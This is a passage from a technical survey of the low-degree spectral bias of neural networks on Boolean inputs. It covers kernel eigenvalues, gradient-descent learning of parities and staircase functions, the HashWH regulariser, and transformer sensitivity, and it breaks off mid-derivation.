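The last factor is the eigenvalue. It depends only on the size $k$ of $S$, because $\Phi$ treats all the inputs alike, so there is one eigenvalue $\mu_k$ per degree. Grouping the points $z$ by their number $r$ of −1s gives Yang and Salman's formula,

$$\mu_k = 2^{-n} \sum_{r=0}^{n} \Phi\!\left(1-\frac{2r}{n}\right) \sum_{j} (-1)^{r-j} \binom{n-k}{j}\binom{k}{r-j},$$

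in which $j$ counts the −1s outside $S$. It needs only $n+1$ values of $\Phi$, although the kernel is a matrix with $2^n$ rows.

The covariance of two coefficients $\hat f(S)$ and $\hat f(T)$ is the average of $\chi_S(x)K(x,y)\chi_T(y)$ over $x$ and $y$. By the eigenvector property, this is $\mu_k$ if $S = T$ and 0 otherwise. Since the coefficients are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, they are independent, and the random network is

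$$f(x) = \sum_S \sqrt{\mu_{|S|}}\; g_S\, \chi_S(x),$$

where the $g_S$ are independent standard Gaussians. (Gorji and colleagues print this formula without the square root, which exaggerates the difference between large and small eigenvalues.)

Gorji and colleagues also state the result for inputs of 0 and 1, where it fails. For the linear function $\sum_i w_i x_i$ with 0/1 inputs, the constant coefficient is half the sum of the weights, and each linear coefficient is half of one weight, up to sign. The constant coefficient therefore depends on the linear ones, so the parity functions are not the eigenvectors. Morales (2025) points out in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* that the kernel of an infinitely wide network does not always have the Fourier basis as its eigenvectors, but it does if the kernel depends only on the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ.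 Recoding the inputs as −1 and +1 before they enter the network solves the problem.

### The weak bias theorem

Yang and Salman prove that the eigenvalues satisfy

$$\mu_0 \ge \mu_2 \ge \mu_4 \ge \dots \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_1 \ge \mu_3 \ge \mu_5 \ge \dots$$

for every fully connected network, whatever its activation, depth and variances. To derive this, take a set $S$ of $k$ inputs and two further inputs $a$ and $b$. Then

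$$\mu_k - \mu_{k+2} = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\chi_S(z)\,(1 - z_a z_b)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_1+\dots+z_n}{n}\right)\right].$$

The middle factor is 0 when $z_a$ and $z_b$ are equal. When they differ, the factor is 2 and $z_a$ and $z_b$ cancel in the sum, which leaves the average of $\chi_S(z)\Phi$ over the other $n-2$ inputs. For these networks, $\Phi$ is a power series with no negative coefficients, and the average of $\chi_S(z)$ times any product of the $z_i$ is 0 or 1, so the difference is never negative.

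The cancellation requires two inputs, so the theorem does not compare even degrees with odd ones. If a network has no biases and an odd activation, meaning that $\varphi(-u) = -\varphi(u)$, then $f(-x) = -f(x)$ and all the even eigenvalues are zero, so $\mu_0$ is smaller than $\mu_1$. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases has weight at degree 4 but none at degree 3, because $\mathrm{relu}(u) - \mathrm{relu}(-u) = u$ and the odd part of the network's function is therefore linear. Gorji and colleagues mention the separate even and odd sequences in a footnote.

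A bigger limitation is that the theorem allows all the eigenvalues to be equal. In that case, the expected share of the weight at degree $k$ is $\binom{n}{k}/2^n$, the same as for a function whose values are independent coin tosses, and most of the weight lies near degree $n/2$.

### Variance per coefficient and weight per degree

The expected weight at degree $k$ is

$$\binom{n}{k}\mu_k ,$$

since there are $\binom{n}{k}$ coefficients, each with variance $\mu_k$. Consider the kernel $e^{\langle x,y\rangle/n}$. Up to a constant factor, it belongs to a network with one hidden layer, exponential activations, no biases and $\sigma_w^2 = 1$. In terms of $z$ it factorises:

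$$e^{(z_1+\dots+z_n)/n} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\cosh\tfrac1n + z_i \sinh\tfrac1n\right).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $\mu_k = (\cosh\frac1n)^{n-k}(\sinh\frac1n)^k$. Each extra degree therefore multiplies the variance of a coefficient by $\tanh\frac1n$, which is about 0.1 for $n = 10$. The table gives the expected shares of the total weight.

| Degree | Number of terms | Share per term | Share of the degree |
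|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 3.9% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.38% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.038% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 210 | 0.0038% | 0.8% |

With 10 inputs, each linear coefficient has a tenth of the constant's variance, but there are ten of them, so degree 1 carries as much weight as degree 0. With 100 inputs, each extra degree shrinks the variance of a coefficient about a hundredfold, but the shares of the total weight at degrees 0 to 4 barely change, at 37%, 37%, 18%, 6% and 1%. Most of the decrease per coefficient is offset by the growing number of coefficients at each degree.

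This network is still low-degree, because the factor $1/k!$ in the number of terms eventually makes the Fourier weight at degree $k$ small. With larger network weights, this happens only at much higher degrees. Setting $\sigma_w^2 = 5$ changes the kernel to $e^{5\langle x,y\rangle/n}$. For 100 inputs, a coefficient's variance still falls about twentyfold with each degree, but the constant term now has less than 1% of the Fourier weight, and more than half of the Fourier weight is at degree 5 or higher.

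There is a simple rule for large $n$. Yang and Salman show that $n^k\mu_k$ approaches the $k$-th derivative of $\Phi$ at 0. Since $\binom{n}{k}$ is about $n^k/k!$, the expected weight at degree $k$ approaches the coefficient of $t^k$ in the power series of $\Phi(t)$. For one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases, for example, scaling the kernel so that $\Phi(1) = 1$ gives

$$\Phi(t) = \frac1\pi\left(\sqrt{1-t^2} + t\,(\pi - \arccos t)\right) = 0.318 + 0.5\,t + 0.159\,t^2 + 0.013\,t^4 + \dots$$

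For one hidden layer of threshold neurons it gives $\frac2\pi\arcsin t$, the same formula as for the noise stability of majority. A second hidden layer applies the same function again, so its kernel is $\Phi(\Phi(t))$. The resulting shares, in percent, are:

| Network without biases, large n | Degree 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 32 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
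| ReLU, two hidden layers | 49 | 30 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Threshold, one hidden layer | 0 | 64 | 0 | 11 | 26 |
| Threshold, two hidden layers | 0 | 41 | 0 | 9 | 50 |

Gorji and colleagues' conclusion holds for shallow ReLU networks, where a quadratic approximation captures over 90% of the expected weight. This figure is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because part of that weight is on the constant term, which contributes nothing to R squared. Adding a second hidden layer raises the constant term's share, but also raises the share of degrees 3 and above in the remaining weight from about 3% to 13%.

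In threshold networks, the Fourier weight moves to high degrees quickly with depth. Each hidden layer multiplies the share of Fourier weight at degree 1 by $2/\pi$, so only about 1% is left after ten layers.

### Low degree without sparsity

All coefficients of the same degree have the same variance, so random initialisation does not systematically favour any pair or triple of inputs. For 236 inputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs, the 16% of the weight at degree 2 is spread over 27,730 terms. Some of these are larger than others by chance, but capturing 90% of the total weight still takes roughly 3,600 of them in addition to the constant and the linear terms. If a trained network of this size has an accurate expansion with a few hundred terms, that sparsity must come from the training data or from training itself.

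### Sampling small networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled random networks and counted how often each function appeared. Their networks had seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one Boolean output. They checked that this architecture could express almost all of the $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. If every function were equally likely, even their largest sample, of $10^{10}$ networks, would almost certainly contain no repeated functions.

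A few functions appeared very often. The frequency of the function with rank $r$ was close to $1/(88.7\,r)$, where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of $2^{128}$. If this curve holds for all the functions, their probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, though a sample of $10^{10}$ can confirm only about the first ten of those orders.

The frequent functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which means that a standard compression method shortens their tables of outputs. A function can have low Lempel–Ziv complexity and still have high degree, as parity does. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar relationship with a measure based on how often flipping one or two inputs changes the output. The one-flip part of this measure is average sensitivity up to a constant factor, and low average sensitivity implies that the Fourier weight is concentrated at low degree. They also derived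 a generalisation bound from the bias towards simple functions.

Yang and Salman repeated the experiment with inputs of −1 and +1 and 10,000 networks for each setting. With ReLUs, a single function accounted for more than 10% of the sample. With erf, an S-shaped activation between −1 and +1, repeats became rarer as $\sigma_w^2$ increased, and at $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ no function appeared twice.

The difference comes from the eigenvalues. For the ReLU networks with $\sigma_w^2 = \sigma_b^2 = 2$, the constant term has more than 80% of the expected weight, so the output often has the same sign on every input. For erf without biases, the even degrees vanish and most of the weight is linear. The seven linear coefficients can combine in many ways, so exact repeats are less common. Increasing $\sigma_w^2$ makes the eigenvalues more equal. For an erf network with 32 layers and $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, all the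 odd eigenvalues are equal. With seven inputs, degrees 1, 3, 5 and 7 then have 11%, 55%, 33% and 2% of the weight, and every odd yes-or-no function is equally likely.

Valle Pérez and colleagues reported that the distribution of the weights made very little difference to their frequency curve. This is expected for ReLUs without biases, because multiplying the weights by a constant only rescales the output. With biases, each degree's share depends only on the ratio of $\sigma_b^2$ to $\sigma_w^2$. For erf, larger weights push the neurons towards the flat ends of the function, where they act like threshold neurons.

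The 0/1 inputs of the original experiment might also have affected its result, since they act somewhat like an added bias. Yang and Salman therefore repeated their own experiment with such inputs. The ReLU networks again computed a few functions more often than others, and the deep erf networks again did not.

### How many flips change a random classifier

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, used the same Gaussian process to study the sign of the output for large $n$. For a given input to a wide random ReLU network, they showed that the nearest input with a different classification is on average at least

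$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\ln n}}$$

flips away. If one flips inputs in random order instead, the number of flips before the classification changes grows in proportion to $n$. For 1,000 inputs, the first formula gives about 5 flips. The second number is about 330, going by their simulations of networks with two hidden layers, where it was close to $n/3$. For a function chosen uniformly at random, the corresponding numbers are one and two. Parity changes with every flip, so the theorem implies that a random network computes it with exponentially small probability.

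Their heuristic argument for the second result uses the slope of the kernel at 1. If the kernel is scaled so that the output has variance 1, flipping one input changes the output by a Gaussian amount with variance about $4\Phi'(1)/n$. If successive changes were independent, their total variance would reach 1 after $n/(4\Phi'(1))$ flips. For ReLU networks, $\Phi'(1)$ is at most 1 at any depth, which gives at least $n/4$ flips.

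De Palma and colleagues also prove that $\Phi(t) \ge t$ for ReLU networks, which leads to a degree bound. Two Gaussian outputs with correlation $\Phi(t)$ have different signs with probability $\arccos(\Phi(t))/\pi$. Under noise of rate $\delta$, the normalised inner product $t$ is close to $1-2\delta$ when $n$ is large, so the expected noise sensitivity is at most about $\arccos(1-2\delta)/\pi$, which is the noise sensitivity of majority. By the lemma in the previous section, all but $\varepsilon$ of the classifier's expected weight is below degree about $3.6/\varepsilon^2$, however deep the network is.

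For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is degree 360, so the guarantee is loose. Taking the sign does, however, move weight to higher degrees. For one hidden layer of ReLUs, the kernel of the classifier is $\frac2\pi\arcsin\Phi(t)$, and its power series has about 68% of its weight at degrees 0 to 2, compared with 98% for the network's real-valued output.

This guarantee does not hold for every activation. With tanh, another S-shaped curve, $\Phi'(1)$ can grow exponentially with depth for some variances. The distance to the nearest differently classified input still scales as $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$, but the constant factor can shrink exponentially with the number of layers. This fits Yang and Salman's result for deep erf networks.

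### Random spiking networks

*Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) proves a related result without using a Gaussian process. In a spiking network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs over several time steps. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and subtracts the threshold from its total. The proof tracks the share of neurons whose output changes from layer to layer. If a small share $\nu$ of the inputs flips, each neuron in the first layer changes with probability of order $\sqrt\nu$. In a wide layer, the share of neurons that change is close to this probability, and that share is used as $\nu$ for the next layer.

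For classifiers with two classes, they conclude that all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the expected weight lies below a degree of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$, and that $\varepsilon$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, though extremely slowly. With one hidden layer, $\varepsilon$ is of order $n^{-1/64}$ times a power of $\log n$. Even without the logarithmic factor, halving $\varepsilon$ takes $2^{64}$ times as many inputs, so the theorem gives no useful bound for networks of realistic size. The degree is also high, at about 70 for the 784 pixels of a small image.

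Araya and colleagues measured the noise sensitivity of random spiking networks with up to 10,000 inputs and five layers. Noise sensitivity increased with depth, but by less than the theorem's bound suggests. They do not know whether the bound's dependence on depth is real or an artifact of the proof.

### What the infinite-width assumption leaves out

In a network of finite width, the coefficients are no longer independent. A network with 236 inputs and three hidden layers of 300 neurons has about 252,000 weights and biases, too few to set its 2.2 million coefficients of degree 3 or lower independently. The expected Fourier weight at each degree is less sensitive to width. With a single hidden layer, the covariance $\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)]$ is the same at every width, so the expected shares in the table hold even for a narrow network. With more layers, the covariance depends on the width.

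An individual network's spectrum can also be far from the average. Even at infinite width, the weight at degree 0 is the square of a single Gaussian coefficient, so some random networks have a large constant term and others almost none. At higher degrees the weight is a sum of many squares and varies less. With ten inputs, its standard deviation at degree 2 is about 21% of its mean.

The available checks suggest that the Gaussian approximation is good for some purposes. De Palma and colleagues' simulations matched it from about 100 inputs upwards, and the measured constant for the distance to the nearest differently classified input was 0.405, against a predicted 0.399. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the probabilities of different labellings of ten images and found good agreement for networks with two hidden layers of 784 neurons. Neither test measures the Fourier weight at high degrees.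 Morales bounds the error in SHAP values caused by deleting terms, and accounts for finite width by including the Wasserstein distance between the finite network and its Gaussian limit. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square difference achievable by pairing random draws of the two. The bound is informative only if this distance is small compared with the output.

The conjugate kernel describes a network only before training, or when only its last layer is trained. When all the layers are trained, a very wide network follows the neural tangent kernel instead, which has the same eigenvectors as the conjugate kernel but different eigenvalues.

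## How gradient descent fits terms of different degree

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that most reduces its error. In a very wide network trained on all $2^n$ inputs, it fits each Fourier coefficient separately, usually the low-degree ones first. Real training sets cover only a small part of the cube, so a network can fit low-degree terms where the target has high-degree ones. Networks of ordinary width also change more during training than the theory of very wide networks assumes, and the terms they have already learned can make others easier to learn.

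### Very wide networks trained on every input

Let $g$ be the target function, and let the loss be half the mean squared error over all inputs. Gradient descent in very small steps changes the vector $\theta$ of all weights and biases at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\mathbb{E}_y\big[(f(y)-g(y))\,\nabla f(y)\big],$$

where $\nabla f(y)$ is the derivative of the output at $y$ with respect to $\theta$. The output at any input $x$ then changes at the rate

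$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\mathbb{E}_y\big[K(x,y)\,(f(y)-g(y))\big], \qquad K(x,y) = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(y).$$

This $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, a tiny change in each of the many weights is enough to fit $g$, so $K$ stays almost constant during training. Like the conjugate kernel, it has the parity functions as eigenvectors, with one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ per degree. Multiplying both sides by $\chi_S(x)$ and averaging over $x$ gives

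$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\hat f(S)-\hat g(S)\big) = -\lambda_{|S|}\,\big(\hat f(S)-\hat g(S)\big).$$

The error in each coefficient therefore shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda_{|S|}t}$, whatever happens to the other coefficients.

For large $n$, $\lambda_k$ is proportional to $n^{-k}$. For one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases, the kernel, scaled so that $\Phi(1)=1$, is

$$\Phi(t) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-t^2} + 2t\,(\pi-\arccos t)\right) = 0.159 + 0.5\,t + 0.239\,t^2 + 0.033\,t^4 + \dots$$

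With 100 inputs, $\lambda_1$ is 0.005 and $\lambda_2$ is about 0.00005, so fitting a quadratic coefficient to a given relative accuracy takes about 100 times as long as fitting a linear one. A coefficient of degree 4 takes about 600,000 times as long as a linear one. The network does not always learn lower-degree terms first, because $\lambda_3$ is zero and it cannot learn $x_1x_2x_3$ at all.

The tangent kernel's share at degree 4 and above is about 10%, compared with 2% for the conjugate kernel of the same network. Yang and Salman predicted from such differences that training all the layers would work better than training only the last one for complex functions and worse for simple ones, and their experimental results matched this prediction.

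The decay formula also applies to the network's initial coefficients. If training stops at time $t$, coefficients with $\lambda_k t$ well above 1 are close to their target values, and those with $\lambda_k t$ well below 1 are still close to their random initial values. Early stopping can therefore leave a network with many small high-degree coefficients unrelated to the target.

### Parities that agree on the training set

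With $m$ training examples $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(m)}$, the average over all inputs becomes an average over the examples. Since $K(x,y)$ is the sum of $\lambda_{|S|}\chi_S(x)\chi_S(y)$ over all $S$, each coefficient now changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat f(S)}{dt} = -\lambda_{|S|}\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\chi_S(x^{(i)})\,\big(f(x^{(i)})-g(x^{(i)})\big).$$

Suppose the training set is the half of the cube on which $x_1x_2x_3 = 1$, and the target is $x_2x_3$. On this half, $x_1$ and $x_2x_3$ are equal, so their coefficients change at rates proportional to $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If the network starts at zero, with the kernel above and 100 inputs, the coefficient of $x_1$ ends at about 0.99 and that of $x_2x_3$ at about 0.01. The network fits every training example, but on the other half of the cube, where $x_1 = -x_2x_3$, its output always has the wrong sign.

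Different parities are orthogonal over the full set of Boolean inputs, but in a random sample of $m$ examples their average product is typically of size $1/\sqrt m$. On the sample, any part of the target that the network has not yet fitted is therefore slightly correlated with every low-degree term, and gradient descent fits these terms fastest.

### Experiments with synthetic targets

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) observed both effects in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*. Their targets had ten input bits and five terms, one of each degree from 1 to 5, all with the same coefficient. They trained fully connected networks with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 neurons on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and computed each network's full Fourier expansion after every pass through the data. They averaged the results over 125 runs, using five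 targets, five training sets per target and five random seeds per training set.

The networks learned the low-degree terms first and never properly learned the high-degree ones. At degrees 2 and 3, the error in the coefficients fell and then rose, while the Fourier weight kept growing. The networks were adding low-degree terms that the target did not contain. With 400 examples, somewhat more weight moved to high degrees, but the error at low degrees still fell and then rose.

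A rough calculation shows why spurious terms can have so much total weight with only 200 examples. In a sample of this size, the average product of two different parities is typically about 0.06 in magnitude. If the network has not learned the terms of degree 4 and 5, they produce apparent coefficients on all 175 terms of degree 1 to 3, with a combined Fourier weight about 1.4 times that of one real term. The experiment supports the kernel account only qualitatively, because the networks were far from infinitely wide and Gorji and colleagues used the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent.

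### The Walsh-Hadamard regulariser

One can counter both problems by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the network's Fourier coefficients. This pushes small coefficients to zero whatever their degree. Gorji and colleagues credit the idea to Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021). Computing the penalty exactly requires evaluating the network on all $2^n$ inputs at every training step, which is impractical when $n$ exceeds about 20.

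Their regulariser, HashWH, penalises sums of Fourier coefficients instead of individual coefficients. At each step, it chooses $b$ random sets of inputs. It starts from the point where every input is +1 and flips every combination of these sets, which gives $2^b$ points. Flipping a set changes the sign of $\chi_S$ exactly when the set shares an odd number of inputs with $S$. Parities whose signs change for the same sets therefore agree at all $2^b$ points. A fast Walsh-Hadamard transform of the network's outputs at these points gives the sum of the coefficients in each group of such parities. The penalty adds up the absolute values of these sums.

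If two large coefficients with opposite signs fall into the same group, they cancel and the penalty misses them. The penalty can then push the network towards a wrong solution in which they cancel exactly. But two different parities respond differently to each random set with probability 1/2, so they share a group with probability $2^{-b}$. With $k$ large coefficients, the probability that a given one shares its group with any of the others is at most $(k-1)/2^b$, which is about 2% for $k = 25$ and $b = 10$. The sets also change at every step, so no pair stays in the same group for long.

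On the ten-input targets, the network trained with the exact penalty recovered all five terms. HashWH came closer to this result as the number of groups rose from 32 to 128 to 256, and removed most of the spurious low-degree terms. Gorji and colleagues then used targets with 25 terms of degree up to 5 and with 25, 50 or 100 inputs. HashWH improved R squared on new inputs at every training set size, up to 200 examples per input. It was also orders of magnitude faster than an earlier approximation by Aghazadeh and colleagues, which repeatedly computes a sparse expansion of the whole network. With 100 inputs, even the regularised networks explained about half of the variance or less.

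The real datasets covered three proteins and the running times of a matrix multiplication program on a graphics processor. They had 13 to 236 binary features, and the training sets had from a few dozen to 2,000 examples. HashWH predicted held-out data better than an unregularised network, random forests, boosted trees and sparse linear regression in nearly all settings, though sometimes by a smaller margin than on the synthetic targets. Two of these datasets use one-hot encoding, so almost all the inputs on which the regulariser evaluates the network are combinations that can't occur.

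The 13-feature protein dataset contains all 8,192 possible variants, so its exact Fourier expansion is known. About 1% of the terms reproduce the measurements with an R squared of 0.96. Among the 100 largest terms, degrees 3 and 4 have about as much Fourier weight as degree 1. The target is sparse, but a linear or quadratic approximation would miss some of its important terms.

Gorji and colleagues also fitted random forests to two of the datasets, computed the forests' exact Fourier expansions, and deleted terms. Deleting the highest-degree terms first reduced accuracy more than deleting the terms with the smallest coefficients first. For the protein data, this nearly follows from Parseval's identity, because every combination of features occurs once. The matrix multiplication result is more informative because those inputs are far from uniform. But neither result directly shows that low-degree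 bias harms neural networks, because the test used random forests.

### How one learned term helps with the next

With a fixed kernel, gradient descent on the whole cube reduces the error in each coefficient at its own rate, so it learns $x_1x_2x_3$ no faster when the target also contains $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$. When the weights change substantially, the kernel changes too, and it matters which other terms the target contains.

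Consider a neuron with activation $\varphi$ and small weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, in a network whose output is still close to zero. Gradient descent changes $w_i$ at a rate proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,x_i\,\varphi'(w\cdot x)\big], \qquad \varphi'(w\cdot x) = \varphi'(0) + \varphi''(0)\,(w\cdot x) + \tfrac12\varphi'''(0)\,(w\cdot x)^2 + \dots$$

Let the target be $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. The constant $\varphi'(0)$ contributes only for $i=1$, because $x_1$ is the only linear term, so $w_1$ starts to grow. Then $w\cdot x$ contains $w_1x_1$, and because the target contains $x_1x_2$, $w_2$ grows at a rate proportional to $w_1$. The square $(w\cdot x)^2$ then contains $2w_1w_2x_1x_2$, which makes $w_3$ grow at a rate proportional to $w_1w_2$. If the weights start at zero and we ignore constants, they initially grow as $t$, $t^2/2$ and $t^4/8$.

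If the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, each of these weights grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three start at zero, they stay at zero. If they start at random values of size $1/\sqrt n$, their initial growth rate is only of order $1/n$.

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer network of width 40 on functions of 30 inputs. The network learned $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ almost perfectly, and its Fourier coefficients approached their targets in order of increasing degree. When trained with the same settings on the last term alone, the network made no progress. A function has the staircase property if, for every term of degree 2 or more, it also has a term made of all but one of that term's inputs. Abbe and colleagues prove that a network can learn sparse functions with this property in polynomial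 time, but their proof assumes sparse random connections, squaring activations and training one neuron at a time.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, replace this condition with a weaker one and study ordinary two-layer networks. A function meets the new condition if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The function $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ satisfies this, although it does not have the original staircase property. The function $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ does not, because its second term adds two new inputs at once.

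Their theorem concerns functions that depend on a fixed number of unknown inputs among $n$. Wide two-layer networks whose weights move substantially can learn such a function from a number of examples proportional to $n$ only if the function has the merged-staircase property. The property is also sufficient for almost all choices of the coefficients. One exception is $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$. Swapping $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$ leaves this function unchanged, so in the limit they analyse, every neuron has equal weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and on $x_3$ and $x_4$. The network then learns equal coefficients for $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$, but the target contains only the first of these terms. By contrast, any method with fixed features needs on the order of $n^3$ examples for functions of degree 3, whether or not they have the merged-staircase property.

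### Larger leaps

When a function lacks the merged-staircase property, the network has to find several inputs at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, order a function's terms to minimize the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, and call this minimum the function's leap. The leap is 1 for $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, 2 for $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, and $k$ for a single parity of degree $k$.

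One conjecture is that a network trained on one new random example per step learns a function of leap $L$ in about $n^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors and for almost all coefficients. With 100 inputs and ignoring constants, $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ alone has leap 4 and would take about a million steps, while $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has leap 2 and would take about 100.

Between leaps, the error should stay nearly constant. In a simulation with 100 inputs, Abbe and colleagues used a target with terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14, each containing the one before. The error fell in four separate drops, and the later terms took on the order of $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps, as the leaps of 4, 4 and 5 predict. They do not prove the conjecture for Boolean inputs in that paper, but they do prove a version for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, with two-layer networks and a modified training procedure.

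### Learning an isolated parity

Networks can learn a single parity if its degree is low enough, even though it has no lower-degree terms that could help. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. For each of their 15 main configurations, they found a learning rate at which at least 20% of runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. In most configurations, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly.

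During the long plateau, training does not seem to be trying sets of inputs at random until it finds the right one. A random search would succeed almost immediately in some runs, but none of a million runs did. Running time depended mainly on the initial weights and little on the order of the examples. Random search would also speed up with every extra neuron, but very wide networks gained no further speed from added width.

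Barak and colleagues explain the gradual progress with a property of majority. Suppose the target is $\chi_S$, with $|S| = k$ and $k$ even, and take a ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1. Up to sign, the gradient for $w_i$ is the average of $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$ over all inputs $x$, counting those where the neuron is inactive as zero. The neuron is active when most bits of $x$ are +1, so this average is half a Fourier coefficient of majority. The coefficient has degree $k-1$ if $i$ is in $S$, because $x_i$ cancels, and degree $k+1$ otherwise. Majority's coefficients shrink as the degree increases (up to about $n/2$), so the weights for bits in $S$ have larger gradients.

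For $n = 101$ and $k = 4$, the gradient is about 0.0004 for a relevant weight and 0.000012 for an irrelevant one. The relative difference is large, but it takes about 3 million examples for the larger gradient to match the sampling noise. In general, the number of examples needed is of order $n^{k-1}$, the same as in the conjecture about leaps. This also helps explain the 2021 staircase experiment. For an isolated parity of degree 10 among 30 inputs, $n^{k-1}$ is about $2\times10^{13}$, far more examples than any feasible training run could use.

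Barak and colleagues turn this calculation into a proof for two-layer ReLU networks, but only with a special initialisation and batches of order $n^k$ examples. In their experiments, training also succeeded with much smaller batches, even of a single example. When they reused a small training set many times, some networks first memorised it and only much later began to predict new examples correctly, a delay known as grokking.

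High-degree parities are also hard to learn when a network is trained on a probability distribution instead of a labelled function. In the uniform distribution over bit strings of length $n$ with an even number of 1s, any $n-1$ bits behave like independent fair coin tosses, but the remaining bit is the parity of the others. Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable phases of matter*, report that recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks trained to predict bits one at a time fail to learn global properties of this kind. In one example, based on a quantum error-correcting code with a 7-by-7 grid of error checks, a convolutional network did not learn the overall parity of the checks when errors were frequent.

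In a one-parameter model of this failure, Kumar and colleagues find that the gradient is proportional to $(1-2r)^n$, where $r$ is the rate at which the model randomly flips bits and $n$ is the number of bits. For $r = 0.25$ and $n = 49$, this factor is about $2\times10^{-15}$. Their more general proof of hardness assumes that training uses only statistics of a few bits at a time. They justify this assumption partly by noting that networks have been observed to prefer local features, so the proof does not independently explain low-degree bias.

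### Which trained networks should have short expansions

A trained network should be close to low-degree if its target is, or if training ends before the network can fit the target's high-degree terms. In the second case, the network is not necessarily sparse. The networks that Gorji and colleagues trained on 200 examples had little weight at high degrees, but spread part of their weight over spurious terms of degree 2 and 3.

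Sparse networks that are not low-degree should arise when the target depends on a few inputs, its leap is small, and there are enough examples to suppress spurious terms. Such a target has few terms, and if some of them form a staircase, learning the lower-degree ones can help the network learn the one with the highest degree. Isolated parities of degree $k = 3$ or $4$ should also produce such networks, provided that training for $n^{k-1}$ steps is feasible. The theorems behind these predictions assume independent, uniformly random inputs. Correlations between inputs could make a high-degree term easier to find, by correlating it with single inputs, or harder to find, if a low-degree term agrees with it on the data.

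Some trained networks should not be well approximated by either low-degree or sparse functions. A network that fits independent coin-toss labels on all $2^n$ inputs has to reproduce a function with most of its Fourier weight near degree $n/2$, spread over a huge number of terms. Networks that start with most of their Fourier weight at high degrees, such as deep erf networks with large initial parameters, can also keep it there during training. In the fixed-kernel regime, training on $m$ examples can change the function only within an $m$-dimensional subspace of the $2^n$-dimensional space of functions. If $m$ is much smaller than $2^n$, most of the random initial function remains after training, even if the target is a single linear term.

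## Sensitivity and noise stability in transformers

The theory in the last two sections mostly concerns fully connected networks, where each neuron in the first layer has a separate weight for every input. A transformer turns each input token into a vector and mixes these vectors in attention layers, which average over positions. Changing one token among many therefore often has little effect. This suggests that functions of high average sensitivity should be difficult for transformers, and that parity should be the most difficult.

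### What one token can change

Let the tokens be $n$ bits. For each position $i$, an attention layer computes a score $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$, and then averages the vectors (after a linear map) with weights

$$\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_s e^{a_{is}}} .$$

If all attention scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, no attention weight over $n$ tokens exceeds $e^{2A}/n$. With $A = 1$ and 1,000 tokens, this bound is about 0.7%. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) starts from a consequence of the bound that Hahn and other researchers had already proved. In a transformer with fixed weights and no layer normalisation, flipping one input bit changes the output at every other position by at most order $1/n$. No single transformer of this kind can compute parity at every input length.

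If it applied to real transformers, the bound would also rule out copying the first bit to the last position, which transformers learn easily. Real transformers can avoid the bound in two ways. First, the scores can grow with $n$: a position whose score exceeds all the others by $\ln n$ gets about half the weight, however long the input is. Second, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. When the components are nearly equal, the division enlarges tiny differences, including those of order $1/n$. Chiang and Cholak (2022) used layer normalisation to construct a transformer that computes parity, but they could not find such a solution by training.

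So transformers can express parity, and the difficulty must lie in learning it.

### Why parity solutions are fragile

Hahn and Rofin first show that a sensitive transformer needs large weights or a large enlargement by layer normalisation. Let $B(x)$ be a bound on the total enlargement across all layers for input $x$. Then

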